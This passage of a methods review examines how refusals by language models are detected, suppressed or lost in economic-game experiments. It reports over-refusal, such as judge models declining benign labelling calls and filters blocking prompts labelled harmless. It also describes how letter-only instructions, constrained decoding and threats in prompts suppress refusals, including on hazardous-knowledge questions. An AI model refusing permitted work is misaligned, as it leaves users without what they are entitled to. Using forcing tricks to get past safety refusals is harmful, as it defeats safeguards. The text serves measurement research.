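4. Count the reply as compliance only if both judges chose "complied".

Hiding the condition matters because a judge told that the model had just refused something might be more likely to label the next reply a refusal. Using judges from other companies reduces the risk that a judge favours replies written in its own style.

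Like Li and colleagues' rule, the rubric classifies a reply by what it delivers. A reply that does the task under a different framing counts as compliance, but an offer to do a different task counts as refusal. In a dictator game, "I'd think of it as sharing with a neighbour, so 5" would count as compliance, and "I could explain the history of this game instead" as refusal. The "clarify" label applies only if the model needs an answer before it can continue.

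How to combine the judges' labels depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to defend. For the main experiment, Jordan treated any disagreement as non-compliance. For the earlier screening of public test prompts, a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges labeled it one. This rule reduces false positives but can miss refusals. A researcher who claims that a model almost never refuses should also report how many replies at least one judge labeled a refusal.

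Suppose two judges each find 90% of refusals and wrongly flag 2% of other replies, and their errors are independent. Requiring a flag from both would find 81% of refusals and wrongly flag 0.04% of other replies. Accepting a flag from either would find 99% and wrongly flag about 4%. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

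### Which way the judges' errors ran

Jordan labelled the 100 replies in the hand check without seeing the judges' labels or the models' names. The table, derived from Jordan's published totals, breaks down the 89 replies on which the two judges agreed. It counts both refusals and partial answers as "declined".

| | Jordan: declined | Jordan: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: declined | 59 | 7 | 66 |
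| Judges: complied | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 60 | 29 | 89 |

The judges missed 1 of the 60 replies that Jordan counted as declining, a recall of 98%, but wrongly flagged 7 of the 29 compliant replies, a specificity of 76%. Their agreement with Jordan, measured by kappa, was about 0.78. Because most of these replies were difficult cases, the judges probably did better on the full set. Like the trained classifiers, they tended to flag too much.

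The judges disagreed on 11 replies, of which Jordan labelled 6 as declined and 5 as compliance. Leaving such replies out of a validation makes the judges look better than they are.

In the main experiment, the two judges agreed 96.8% of the time on whether one model, Gemini 3 Flash, had complied, but they gave different labels in 20% to 29% of its trials, depending on the condition. Most of these disagreements must therefore have been about which of the three non-compliance labels applied, possibly because of partial answers. They would have little effect on a study that reports only compliance, but they could greatly change the count of outright refusals.

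### Judges that decline to judge

A judge is itself a language model, so it can refuse the labelling task. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges four tasks. In one, the judges had to choose the more relevant of two passages from a collection of medical papers about COVID-19. A Claude Sonnet model declined 24.7% of these calls, a Claude Opus model declined 5.1%, and the other 23 declined none.

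The paper counts a call as declined only if the provider marks it as declined, so some of these calls may be provider blocks. The program couldn't read another 22.4% of the Sonnet judge's replies as a choice. If a judge declined in ordinary words without triggering the provider's marker, its reply would have ended up in that group.

A missing verdict doesn't show that the model under test complied, so recording it as "not a refusal" can hide refusals on the very topics that make models reluctant. When a verdict was missing, Jordan sent the judge a shorter excerpt of the reply, then an even shorter one, and recorded the judgement as blocked if every attempt failed. Only 2 of 32,400 verdicts in the main experiment were missing.

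Judges can also change their verdict when a researcher rewords the instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each judge the same prompt twice to measure how often its answer changed without any rewording, then sent a reworded version. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points beyond the drop from repetition alone. In the tasks with two possible answers, the additional drop was 3.4 to 5.7 points. Merging the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so much of the difference came from the number of options.

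None of these tasks involved labelling refusals, but the result is still a reason to use a few clearly defined labels rather than a fine-grained refusal score, and to run the judge with at least two wordings of the rubric.

### Where people disagree

Human labels are the standard for all of these tools, but people disagree about what a refusal is, and the definition can greatly change the refusal rate. Reuter and Schulze counted 646 of the 1,706 replies (38%) as refusals. Of these, 346 were outright rejections, 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt, 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it, and 3 urged the user to consider ethics or safety. Counting only outright rejections would cut the refusal rate to 20%, a change far larger than the 3.5% error rate of their best classifier.

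Responses that correct a false assumption are especially hard to classify. Jordan's rubric separates requests for information from requests to produce something. If a user asks what dose of lemon juice cures cancer, "none, because it doesn't" is the right answer and counts as compliance. If the user asks for an advertisement claiming that lemon juice cures cancer, the same correction counts as a refusal because the model has not written the advertisement.

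A game prompt is a request for a move, so it counts as a request to produce something. A model told that it has 10 dollars to divide might reply, "I can't own money, so there is nothing to divide." That may be true, but the reply contains no amount, so it is a refusal under Jordan's rule. Another labeller could reasonably call it a misunderstanding, so the rubric should include a rule for such cases before labelling starts.

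Disagreement between people also limits how well any detector can score. Suppose three people label 100 replies and all agree on 90. If there are only two possible labels, they split two to one on each of the other 10, so a detector can match at most two of the three people on those replies. Its average agreement with them cannot exceed (90 + 10 × 2/3) / 100, or 96.7%. A detector that scores close to this limit may be as good as the labels allow. A high score against a single set of labels, such as BERT's 96.5%, partly measures how well the detector has learned one labelling scheme.

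### Testing a detector on game transcripts

The checks of these classifiers and judges against human labels did not use economic games. In a game, "I refuse" can be a move, "I can't" can explain a move, and actual refusals may be very rare. A validation for games has to cover all three problems.

The first step is to hand-label a sample that includes replies the detector did not flag. Two people should label each reply separately, and they should see the rules of the game but not the detector's verdict or the model's name. They can count a reply as a move if they can calculate the payoffs from it.

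Suppose a detector flags 40 of 5,000 game replies, and the labellers confirm 30 of them as refusals. They then read 500 of the 4,960 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find 2 refusals. Scaled up, this suggests the detector missed about 20 refusals, so it found 30 of roughly 50 and its recall is 60%. But one refusal more or less in the sample would change the estimate considerably. Estimated recall would be 75% if the labellers had found 1 refusal and 50% if they had found 3.

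When natural refusals are this rare, a researcher can measure recall by inserting known ones:

1. Collect about 100 refusals to play, including polite deflections, offers to explain the game, corrected assumptions and replies with no stock phrase.
2. Collect a similar number of decoys, which are real moves containing refusal-like words, such as "I refuse this offer" or "I'm sorry, but I defect".
3. Mix both sets into ordinary game replies, in the same format, and run the detector without any sign of which replies are planted.
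4. Calculate recall from the planted refusals and the false-alarm rate from the decoys.

If the detector finds 92 of 100 planted refusals, its recall on them is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%. The decoys test how it handles difficult moves, but its false-alarm rate on them doesn't apply to the whole experiment, where most moves are easier to recognise. The researcher needs the random sample of ordinary replies to estimate the overall false-alarm rate.

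Drawing on the experiment by Feng and colleagues, a researcher can also put an apology in front of a set of genuine moves, put a neutral sentence in front of the same moves, and compare the labels. If the detector labels the moves as refusals only when they follow the apology, it is reacting to the wording.

The planted refusals must resemble the ones the model would write. Refusals invented by a researcher are likely to contain obvious phrases and make recall look too high. It is better to get them from the same model, for example by giving it versions of the game that it declines, such as one in which the players divide stolen medicine. Even these may differ from its refusals in an ordinary game, because an objection to theft may be worded differently from a statement that the model has no preferences. The researcher should therefore report recall separately for each kind of planted refusal,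 since a detector could find every moral objection and miss most of the polite deflections.

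## Can the answer format keep a model from refusing?

Some answer formats make a refusal less likely, and others prevent one from appearing at all, so even a perfect detector would find nothing. Most game experiments restrict the format of the reply so that a program can read thousands of answers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), for example, four models played the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and had to put their choices inside double square brackets. Other experiments ask for a single letter, a number or a labelled data field.

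### Four ways to restrict a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses those probabilities to pick the next token. The common answer formats affect different points in this process.

| Format | What the researcher does | Can a refusal appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pick an option | Adds a sentence such as "Answer only with C or D" | Yes, but it is often less likely |
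| Prefill, an answer begun for the model | Writes the first words of the reply, such as "My move is", and lets the model continue | Yes, but it has to follow those words |
| First-token scoring | Compares the probabilities of "C" and "D" as the first token and reads no text | Only if the researcher also scores a refusal option |
| Constrained decoding | Blocks every token that would break a set format | Only if the format has room for one |

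All four are kinds of forced choice, meaning they tell or compel the model to pick a listed option. Prefill is becoming less available. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 no longer support it.

Constrained decoding is the strictest of the four. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that runs once for every token:

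1. Work out which tokens could come next without breaking the format.
2. Have the model compute its usual scores for all tokens.
3. Mask the forbidden tokens, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. Pick a token from those that remain, add it to the reply, and start again.

The researcher usually writes the format as a JSON schema, which specifies the fields a reply must contain and the values they may take. A schema for the prisoner's dilemma could have one field, "move", with the permitted values "C" and "D".

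### What masking does to a likely refusal

Suppose a model is about to answer a prisoner's dilemma, and its most likely first token is "I". In this example, "I" always begins a refusal such as "I can't take part".

| First token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.6 | 0 |
| "C" | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| "D" | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

In 1,000 free replies, the model would refuse about 600 times, cooperate 300 times and defect 100 times. With the mask, it would cooperate about 750 times, defect 250 times and never refuse. A second model that never refuses and cooperates 75% of the time would produce the same masked results, so the researcher couldn't tell the two apart. If the program always picks the most likely token, the first model would refuse every time without the mask and cooperate every time with it.

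The 75% figure still measures how often the model cooperated in replies where it would have made a move anyway, but it doesn't show that the model was willing to play.

A researcher who can see the probabilities can report how much the mask removed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* calls the total probability of the permitted answers, before rescaling, the validity rate. It is 0.4 in the example. In that study's ultimatum game, it ranged from 93.8% to 99.5% across four models, so a mask would have removed little. But the researchers had reworded their prompts to raise this rate before running the experiment, and the prompts described a named participant whose decision the model had to fill in. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse a direct request to play. Many researchers can't calculate the rate because companies that host models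 rarely reveal token probabilities, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*.

### Refusals that bypass the schema

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer structured output modes that rely on constrained decoding, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). At least two of these modes still allow safety refusals. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* says that such a refusal arrives in a separate field called "refusal". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that the refusal message takes precedence over the schema and that the response carries the stop reason "refusal". A researcher who reads only the "move" field of a response could miss either kind of refusal.

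Both pages describe this exit only for refusals on safety grounds. It isn't available to a model that would have replied "I have no preferences about money", and OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, even if the input is unrelated to it. A refusal to play for reasons other than safety is therefore likely to be recorded as a move.

A schema can also change the prompt. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction that explains the expected format, and that instruction could lower the refusal rate even without the schema's limits on what the model may write.

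### What happens without a forcing instruction

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that forcing a model to choose an answer hides its reluctance to give one. The paper tested ten models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models prompted the models to pick exactly one answer.

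When Röttger and colleagues listed the options but left out the forcing instruction, four models gave no valid answer to any proposition. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63% it argued for both sides, and in 22% it argued for one side. They classed only 6% as refusals to answer, though many of the other replies also withheld the requested choice. The two labellers had disagreed in 10 cases about whether the reply was a refusal.

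They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-3.5, which had given at most one valid answer without an instruction, now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. Both versions of GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when threats were added. A low refusal rate under forced choice thus partly measures how a model responds to the particular instruction used.

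The format also changed the answers. The researchers compared forced multiple choice with free text, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance, for one version of GPT-3.5 and one of Mistral. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. Both formats required the model to take a side, so these reversals come from the change of format and setting rather than from pressure to choose. In a game, a model might likewise pick a different move from a list than it would in free text.

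### The first token can disagree with the written answer

First-token scoring assumes that the most likely option letter is the answer the model would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this assumption on six chat models with 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. For Llama 2 7B, the most likely letter differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. For the largest Llama 2 model, they differed in as few as 13.3%.

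Refusals caused much of this gap between first-token answers and written replies. Llama 2 7B refused in up to 51.4% of its written replies. The researchers included "Refused" among the options they scored, but the first token could still indicate an opinion when the written reply declined to give one. Replies that opened with a word such as "Sure" caused further mismatches.

The method is least reliable when a refusal is most likely. If "I" has a probability of 0.99, the scores for "C" and "D" might be 0.006 and 0.004, and the program would record cooperation because of a difference of 0.002. Such small differences can reflect the prompt's wording more than any preference. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without a sample. The written answers were spread more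 evenly.

Stricter instructions generally lowered the refusal rate in the written replies too. All the models except Llama 2 7B refused most often under the mildest instruction. Reading the replies therefore can't show whether a model would have refused under a milder instruction.

### The same questions with and without options

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares matched multiple-choice and open-ended versions of questions from a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Models often refuse such questions, so the benchmark is useful for measuring whether a format hides refusals. To make the open-ended versions, the researchers removed the options and reworded about a fifth of the questions so that they made sense on their own.

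Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both received both versions. In the open-ended version, each model responded to every question eight or ten times, and a phrase list flagged the refusals. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt included an instruction to output only a letter, and a reply counted as a refusal if the most likely first token was not A, B, C or D.

Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended requests and Qwen about 1%. In multiple choice, refusals were close to zero, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended attempts. Llama also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. The two ways of counting refusals aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from more than half to almost none.

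The researchers then varied the multiple-choice prompt to find which part mattered. They measured the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I" on 154 questions that it usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. A sentence explaining that the question had exactly one correct option left that probability between about 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and its position in the prompt made no clear difference.

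The instruction to give only a letter suppressed refusals without any masking. Many game prompts contain the same kind of instruction. The four options were in the prompt throughout, so listing them was not enough to suppress refusals.

Starting with "I" was a good sign of refusal here, since 99.5% of Llama's open-ended refusals did so and only 1.7% of its other replies did. It would be a poor sign in a game, where a model can also answer "I cooperate".

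### Evidence from inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues also tracked how the answer forms from layer to layer, using a tuned lens, which estimates from any layer which token the model would produce next. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model usually refused the open-ended question. The probability of a refusal word stayed near zero in every layer. In the open-ended version, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually, starting at about layer 11 in Llama.

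The researchers also measured how closely Llama's internal activity on each prompt aligned with the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that distinguishes prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. A score of 0 means no alignment. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones about 0.34. Questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but only about 0.035 in multiple choice, close to the harmless prompts. The result for Qwen was much weaker.

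These measurements show that the two formats produce different internal activity, but they do not show that choosing a letter causes the refusal to disappear. To test that, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. However, most of the suppression remained, and in Qwen the refusals did not return.

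### How far the result applies to games

A refusal to play a harmless game is usually more like the disclaimers in the political questionnaire than a refusal to share dangerous knowledge. In the questionnaire, a forcing instruction turned most of GPT-3.5's invalid responses into valid ones but barely affected GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the two in the study by Epifantsev and colleagues are small, so the size of the effect in current models playing economic games is uncertain.

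None of these studies tested the effect of answer format directly, by giving the same model the same game in free text, with a letter-only instruction and under a schema, and counting the refusals in each.

There is also no standard correction for how a forced format changes the answers. Didenko and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on the direction of the effect. In one, survey answers became closer to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural tendencies were stronger without fixed options. In a third, answers were fairly consistent with and without fixed options.

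A researcher may still have a good reason to force a choice. If a company uses a model in a bidding system that accepts only a number, a realistic test would also accept only a number. Röttger and colleagues recommend matching the test to the way people will use the model. The resulting data can show what the model picks when it has to choose, but they can't show that it rarely objects to playing.

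### Adding an option to decline

The simplest remedy is to add "I decline to play" to the list of moves, or an equivalent value to the schema. This option should be separate from a neutral answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, point out that a middle category such as "maybe" does not let a model leave a question unanswered. They also note that nobody had studied how forced answers change when the list includes a choice not to answer.

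The closest evidence comes from a study of how models choose software tools. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models a request and a list of ten tools and asked which tool to use. In 200 of the questions, no tool fitted and the right answer was "None". Lee tested each model in English and Korean, with free text and with constrained decoding that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Constrained decoding clearly lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, and the share did not clearly change in the other two. The largest fall was 29.5 percentage points, from 65.0% to 35.5%. With constrained decoding, the models picked the right tool more often in all six combinations, so the constraint seems to have made them more likely to name a tool whether or not one fitted.

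Masking can hide refusals even when declining is a permitted answer. Suppose the first token is "I", as in "I can't take part", with probability 0.6, "C" with 0.28, "D" with 0.10 and the label for declining with 0.02. After masking removes "I", the model declines only 0.02 / 0.4 = 5% of the time, although it would have refused in about 60% of free replies. The mask spreads the probability of "I" across all the permitted answers in proportion to what they already had, instead of moving it all to the decline option.

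A decline option can raise the refusal rate as well as reveal it, because a model that would otherwise have played may choose to decline. A researcher can estimate this effect by running the game with and without the option. The prompt must specify the payoffs if a player declines, or the option becomes one more move to reason about. The option's position also affects how often models choose it. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which one model chose the first of four letters 34.6% of the time and the last 15.8%, although the questions were balanced. Rotating three options through every position triples the number of versions to run.

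### Adding an open-ended comparison

An open-ended arm gives the model the same game without the letter-only instruction or the schema. Suppose a researcher sends 200 requests in each of three versions and gets these results:

| Version | Refusals | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperation among moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 30 | 119 | 51 | 70% |
| Free text with a letter-only instruction | 4 | 147 | 49 | 75% |
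| The same instruction with a schema | 0 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

A researcher who ran only the schema version might conclude that the model never refuses, but it refused 15% of requests when it could write freely. The instruction accounts for most of the drop in refusals. Defections also fell, from 51 to 40, and refusals turning into cooperation can't explain that. With 200 requests per version, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the researcher would need more data before concluding that the format changed the moves of a model that was already willing to play.

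A format often changes several things at once, so the middle version is needed to separate their effects. Lee found that stopping the smallest model's Korean replies after one line lowered correct "None" answers by 20.0 points, and that then adding the mask raised them by 19.5 points. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a change of half a point.

This remedy needs more requests, longer replies and a detector that the researcher has checked on game transcripts. It also lets the model reason before it moves, which can change the move for reasons unrelated to refusal. Refusal rates are therefore easier to compare across versions than moves are.

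### Converting free text into moves

A researcher can let the model write freely instead of restricting its reply, then use a second program to identify its move. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label free text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. In a check of 200 replies, its labels matched human labels on 99% of one model's replies and 100% of the other's. Only 10 of the 200 replies were "neither", so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 recognises refusals.

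Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled survey answers. It reached 99% accuracy with about 1,000 training examples and 96% with 80, compared with 55% for string matching. The method therefore mainly requires labelling a few dozen to a few hundred replies by hand and running a second model on every reply.

The converter also needs a label for replies that contain no move. Wachter and colleagues had a model rate free text on a four-step agreement scale or mark it "Prefer Not to Answer", and they analysed avoidance separately from the opinions. For the prisoner's dilemma, the labels could be "cooperate", "defect" and "no move". Without the third label, the converter would have to assign a move to every refusal, so the choice would still be forced, but during conversion.

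## Where can refusals disappear between the model and the results table?

Even when the answer format allows a refusal, the refusal may not appear in the results. Researchers usually run game experiments with a program that sends thousands of requests, looks for a move in each reply and averages the moves. The code that handles lost connections and badly formatted answers can also remove refusals.

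| Step | How a refusal can disappear |
|---|---|
| Provider filter | The company's filter stops the request, and the program logs a technical error or an empty reply. |
| Model reply | A length limit cuts the reply off before its meaning is clear. |
| Parser (the code that looks for a move) | The parser finds the name of an option inside the refusal and records it as a move. |
| Retry | The program repeats the request until it gets a move and saves only the last reply. |
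| Default move | The program records a preset move, such as "defect", whenever it finds none. |
| Exclusion | The researcher deletes the games that have no move. |
| Average | The results table gives the cooperation rate in the remaining games but not the number of requests. |

### Provider blocks

In the screen of 7,664 test prompts, Jordan separated three layers at which a request can fail. A filter can stop it before or while the model writes, the model can write a refusal, or a second filter can withhold the finished reply. The first filter had a large effect for one model, while the second withheld only four replies across six models.

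| Model | Prompts blocked by the first filter | Written refusals | Both, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 146 | 1,029 | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | 20.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1,990 | 26.0% |

The two Gemini models had 38 and 19 blocks. For Opus 5, the filter accounted for half of all refusals, and 517 of the 794 blocked prompts came from test sets that label them harmless.

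GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 have almost equal refusal rates when the blocks are included, but counting only written refusals makes GPT-5 mini's rate twice as high as Opus 5's. The rate also depends on which prompts are in the denominator. Jordan's refusal rate of 11.5% for Opus 5 matches 790 written refusals among the 6,870 prompts that passed the filter, but those refusals make up only 10.3% of all the prompts.

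Whether to count a block as a refusal depends on what the count is for. A company that wants a model to bargain on its behalf gets no move whether the model refuses or a filter blocks the output, so its count should include blocks. A researcher studying the model's own choices learns little from a block, because the filter made the decision. Reporting blocks and model refusals separately serves both purposes.

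The program has to save more than the text of the reply to distinguish blocks from technical faults. Jordan identified blocks from the stop reasons, policy error codes and block reasons that providers return with or instead of a reply. These signals vary between companies. For example, the structured output modes of OpenAI and Anthropic signal blocks differently. When Jordan used Gemini models as judges, their safety filter sometimes returned an empty string and no error. A program that saves only text would record a blank reply that looks like a technical fault.

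### Replies that the parser misreads

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games in which the options had neutral names such as J and F. The parser searched each reply for one of these letters, so it could record a refusal as a move if the refusal named an option. Affonso randomised which letter stood for cooperation, so such errors would pull a cooperation rate towards 50% and would not show up as missing data.

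A parser can also discard valid moves. The filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* removed replies shorter than 50 characters because the researchers assumed they had no substance. They exempted numerical ratings, since a valid rating can be a single character. In a game, the 50-character rule would delete the reply "cooperate".

A model may also give a judgement but decline to express it on a numerical scale. For example, when asked to rate the fairness of a split from 0 to 10, it might reply, "Keeping 8 of the 10 dollars is unfair, but I won't put a number on it." A refusal detector might flag this reply, although the model declined only the scale. The researcher could record it as a judgement without a rating and count it separately from replies that give no judgement.

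Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a similar scheme for moral dilemmas. The models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model classified each one as favouring one action, favouring the other, or not clearly committing to either. Huang recorded policy refusals separately. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply.

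### Retries and default moves

Suppose a model refuses to play a prisoner's dilemma 20% of the time, cooperates 72% of the time and defects 8% of the time. Out of 100 requests, it plays about 80 games and cooperates in about 72 of them, or 90%. If the program instead repeats each request until it gets a move, it records 100 complete games, about 90 of which show cooperation. The program sends about 125 requests to get those games, and the results leave out the 25 or so refusals. The cooperation rate is the same as if the researcher had deleted the refusals, but no games are missing, so the reader can't tell from the number of games that the model ever refused.

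Limiting the number of retries does little to stop them from hiding refusals. If a model refuses half of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses an initial request and all five retries is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The results table would then report a refusal rate of 1.6% instead of 50%.

Real refusals are more stable than that. Jordan took the prompts each model had refused, excluding those in the harmful set, and sent them to that model four more times. Under the main scoring rule, the share of these prompts that drew both a refusal and some other reply ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed raised the share to between 21.8% and 34.5% for every model. Retrying would therefore hide some refusals but not others, and borderline refusals are the most likely to disappear.

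Retries can also distort an average over several versions of a game. Suppose a model always plays version A and cooperates half of the time. It refuses version B 80% of the time but cooperates whenever it plays. If a researcher sends 100 requests for each version and deletes the refusals, 120 games remain and the cooperation rate is 58%. If the researcher instead retries each refused request until the model plays, there are 200 games and the rate is 75%, because version B now contributes 100 games instead of 20.

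Some retries are harmless. Affonso's program retried up to five times and doubled the waiting time after each failure, a standard way to handle an overloaded server. But a provider may also return an error code when it blocks a request. If the program treats all errors alike, it will resend the blocked request and may finally log it as a connection failure.

If the program enters a default move when the model refuses, it replaces the refusal with a choice the model never made. In the example, recording every refusal as defection gives a cooperation rate of 72%, and recording every refusal as cooperation gives 92%. In a repeated game, the default move also becomes part of the history that both players see. If the program enters "defect" in round 3, the other player may retaliate in round 4, and the model then has to respond to a conflict it did not start.

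### Why deleting refusals creates selection bias

Researchers often compare two versions of a game, such as a prisoner's dilemma about sales and the same dilemma about weapons. Random assignment makes the two sets of games comparable at the start, but the version can affect whether the model later refuses. If the researcher keeps only the games in which the model made a move, the two sets may no longer be comparable, because the version affected which games stayed in the data.

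Suppose the model cooperates in 60 of 100 sales games and defects in 40. In the weapons version, 30 of those defections become refusals and nothing else changes.

| Version | Cooperate | Defect | Refuse | Cooperation among moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Weapons | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |

The weapons version seems to raise cooperation by 26 percentage points, even though the model cooperated equally often in both versions. Running more games would not remove this distortion. It could also occur with equal refusal rates, because refusals could replace defections in one version and cooperation in the other.

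Jordan's experiment with a large request followed by a smaller one shows how much this kind of selection can change an estimate. Some models partly or fully granted the large request. Jordan kept every trial in the main analysis and, as a check, reported a second analysis restricted to trials in which the model had refused the large request. On one set of borderline requests, making the large request first lowered how often Gemini 3 Flash granted the smaller one by 13.9 percentage points over all trials and by 28.0 points in the restricted set. Both figures are imprecise because the set had only 36 requests.

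### When refusals fall unevenly across groups

*Refusal Is Not Scored* examines what researchers lose when they delete refusals before measuring bias. Three small models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral, answered prompts about North Koreans and Americans, many of them with a mental illness. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the other asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 replies. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The second set, which included the apostrophe example, showed a similar imbalance.

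Deleting these replies removes the clearest sign of unequal treatment and changes how much each model contributes to the averages. In the first set, Llama wrote 40 of the 160 remaining replies about Americans but only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans. The average for North Koreans therefore comes mostly from the two models that never refused.

Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because it made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated. Seven tools, including word lists and model judges, scored the replies. One word list gave replies about North Koreans a bias score 2.16 times as high as replies about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. A Mistral judge flagged replies about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 3.78 times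 as often when they were included.

The ratio rose for only one tool, the word list HurtLex, and it rose by accident. HurtLex contains the word "can", and the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched. Without that entry, the increase disappeared.

The researchers recommend that bias studies report each group's refusal rate alongside the scores for completed replies. The same advice applies to game experiments. If a model often refuses to bargain with people from one country, its average offer to them covers only the games it played and could look fair.

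### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who has lost some moves can still calculate how much they could change the result. In the 100 games where the model refused 20 times and cooperated in 72 of the other 80, the reported cooperation rate is 90%. The rate over all 100 games would be 72% if the model would have defected in all 20 missing games, and 92% if it would have cooperated in all of them. Without assumptions about the missing games, the researcher can conclude only that the rate is between 72% and 92%.

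In general, if a is the share of games with a move and c is the cooperation rate among those games, then

lowest rate = a × c

highest rate = a × c + (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the bounds are 0.72 and 0.92. The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of missing games. Including the refusals could lower the reported 90% by up to 18 percentage points but raise it by at most 2.

These bounds are for estimating how often the model would cooperate if it played every game. A researcher who only wants to describe what happened can skip them and report 72% cooperation, 8% defection and 20% refusal. The bounds don't include chance variation between samples, so the total uncertainty is larger.

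Missing refusals affect comparisons more than single rates. Suppose the same model, in a second version of the game, never refuses and cooperates 80% of the time. The reported cooperation rate is 10 percentage points higher in the first version. But the first version's rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, so the difference could be from -8 to +12 points, and it is unclear which version has more cooperation.

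A researcher can narrow the range by assuming that the model would have cooperated no more often in the missing games than in the ones it played. This lowers the upper limit from 92% to 90%. But the researcher can't test this assumption with the 100 games, and so should report the wider range too.

Jordan calculated such bounds for trials in which the two judges disagreed or a verdict was missing. For Opus 5, the effect of a previous refusal stayed between +33.5 and +39.3 percentage points whatever the missing labels were. The judges often disagreed about Gemini 3 Flash's replies, and the effect for that model could have been anywhere from -27.2 to +18.0 points, so it is unclear whether a previous refusal raised or lowered the rate.

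### Dates and settings

A refusal rate describes a service as it ran at a particular time. For eight of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment, the company can assign the same model name to an updated version, so a later run could produce different refusals even if the researcher's code stayed the same. Providers can also withdraw a model. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on games about AI risks, but providers withdrew two of them, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before the researchers could repeat the runs.

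Huang treats the model version, the request settings and the date of the request as part of the system being measured. The study covers ten models in 23 configurations, which differ partly in how much the model reasons before it answers. Two of its 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary medicine, triggered refusals from particular providers. Huang analysed those two separately and used the other 18 for every model in the main results. This keeps the comparison fair, but the main results exclude the dilemmas that triggered these refusals.

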